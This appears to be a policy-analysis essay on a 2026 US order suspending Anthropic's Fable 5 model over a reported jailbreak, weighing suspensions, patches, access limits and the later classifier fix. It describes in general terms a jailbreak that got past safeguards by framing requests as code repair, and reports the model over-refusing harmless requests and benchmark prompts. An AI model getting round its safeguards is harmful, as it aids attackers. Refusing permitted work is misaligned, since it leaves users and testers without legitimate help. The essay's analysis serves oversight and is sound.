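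Mowshowitz replied that the bear had never left its cage, because Fable 5 was supposed to repair code. That goes too far, because Fable 5 had refused to review the same code, and Anthropic later accepted that its safeguards should have blocked the behaviour. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the experts' letter, had a better reply. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it to find every security bug. He said Amazon was not claiming otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Stamos was campaigning against the order, but CAISI could have checked this factual claim in a day or two.

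The case for precaution therefore supports a suspension that lasts until testers have examined the jailbreak, but not an open-ended one, because the estimated probability of the worst outcome should change as soon as testers start trying to produce it. If skilled people with full access spend several days on the technique and get only what GPT-5.5 would have given them, the 0.8% threshold may no longer be met even for a very large *H*.

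A cautious regulator also has to weigh the dangers of withdrawal. During those 19 days, an attacker may have found a critical flaw that defenders would have used Fable 5 to repair. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in comments reported by Nolan that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. That would leave officials with worse evidence next time.

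Some deference to officials in an emergency is still sensible. Mowshowitz considered the jailbreak claim nonsense, but he thought that the White House needed the power to have a model taken offline for a good reason, and that Anthropic should have complied on 12 June while it argued its case. A developer that is right about the jailbreak loses little from a two-day pause but far more from one with no end date, so officials are more likely to get its cooperation if they promise an end date.

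### Measures short of withdrawal

The measures in a graded response differ in cost and in the share of harm they prevent, so each has its own threshold. A full withdrawal that passes the rule by itself may still be a worse choice than a milder measure. Suppose a full withdrawal costs 200 and prevents 50% of the harm, while blocking only programming and security requests costs 40 and prevents 45%. With *H* at 2,000, the full withdrawal costs 160 more and prevents at most 100 more in harm, so the regulator should never choose it, however strong the evidence of the jailbreak. If the partial block prevented only 30% of the harm, the full withdrawal would prevent up to 400 more, and the regulator should prefer it once *p* exceeded 160 / 400, or 40%.

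Urgent joint testing is a small enough burden that any plausible report should trigger it. The developer and CAISI would rerun the technique together and search past conversations for it. Anthropic was well placed to run such a search in June, because it had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for three days when the order arrived, so the records should have covered nearly all of that time. If the investigators knew what to look for, a search could have shown within hours whether anyone else was using the technique.

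A regulator can require a patch once testers have confirmed that a technique gets past the safeguards, even if they have not shown that it helps attackers much. Requiring a patch is the closest equivalent of a vehicle recall. The regulator should set a deadline and let testers try variations of the original prompt on the patched model. It also needs to ask how many harmless requests the patch will block, since a developer under pressure can stop almost any jailbreak by making the model refuse more.

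Identity checks are useful when the danger depends on who is asking. They would stop casual misuse and give investigators somebody to trace, though a foreign intelligence service could probably get past them with a false identity or a hired American. They also take time to build, so a regulator that wants them available in an emergency would have to require developers to build them beforehand.

Limited access keeps a model available to the people who would lose most from a shutdown. Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Mowshowitz argues that there was no reason to take it from them, because the jailbreak concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 did not have. This argument is convincing if the jailbreak prompted the order, but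 much less so if officials were worried about who had access to Mythos.

The developer can also limit what the model does. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all programming and security requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

If officials have a credible claim of severe harm and no time to test it, they can order a short suspension that lapses unless testers confirm the claim. With an automatic expiry after, say, 72 hours, officials would have to produce evidence to keep the model offline. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so the model would have stayed offline even if everyone had stopped working on the problem. Officials might renew a suspension by habit, so each extension should depend on a new test result, not the original warning. The suspension should not expire automatically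 if the developer withholds the access that testers need.

### What the June remedy achieved

Anthropic ended the dispute with the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If CAISI's researchers rated the original safeguards as highly as Anthropic reports, the government's own testers disagreed that those safeguards were too weak to leave in service.

The 99% figure measures how the classifier performs against one technique, not against other rewordings of the same request or jailbreaks unrelated to repairing code. An attacker who knows that "fix this code" no longer works will try something else. The patch was worth making because it lowered the risk from a prompt that had become famous, but a regulator would need tests on many variations to know whether it made the model much harder to misuse.

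The patch caused more refusals of harmless requests, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The safeguards had been strict from the start. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the shutdown, independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened 100% of the time. Excessive blocking therefore makes a model less useful and harder for outsiders to assess.

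Developers can later refine a safeguard that blocks too many harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for a separate classifier, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier to allow more harmless biology questions while still catching dangerous ones. The work took several weeks. A regulator that requires an emergency patch could reasonably accept one that blocks too much at first and ask the developer to refine it afterwards.

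Anthropic also offered the government wider early access to future models and their safeguards, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* presents as part of the settlement. Lutnick lifted the controls on the same day that Anthropic publicly repeated that probably no model can ever be proof against jailbreaks. Once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak they knew about, officials accepted a model that almost certainly had others, whatever they had asked for during the negotiations.
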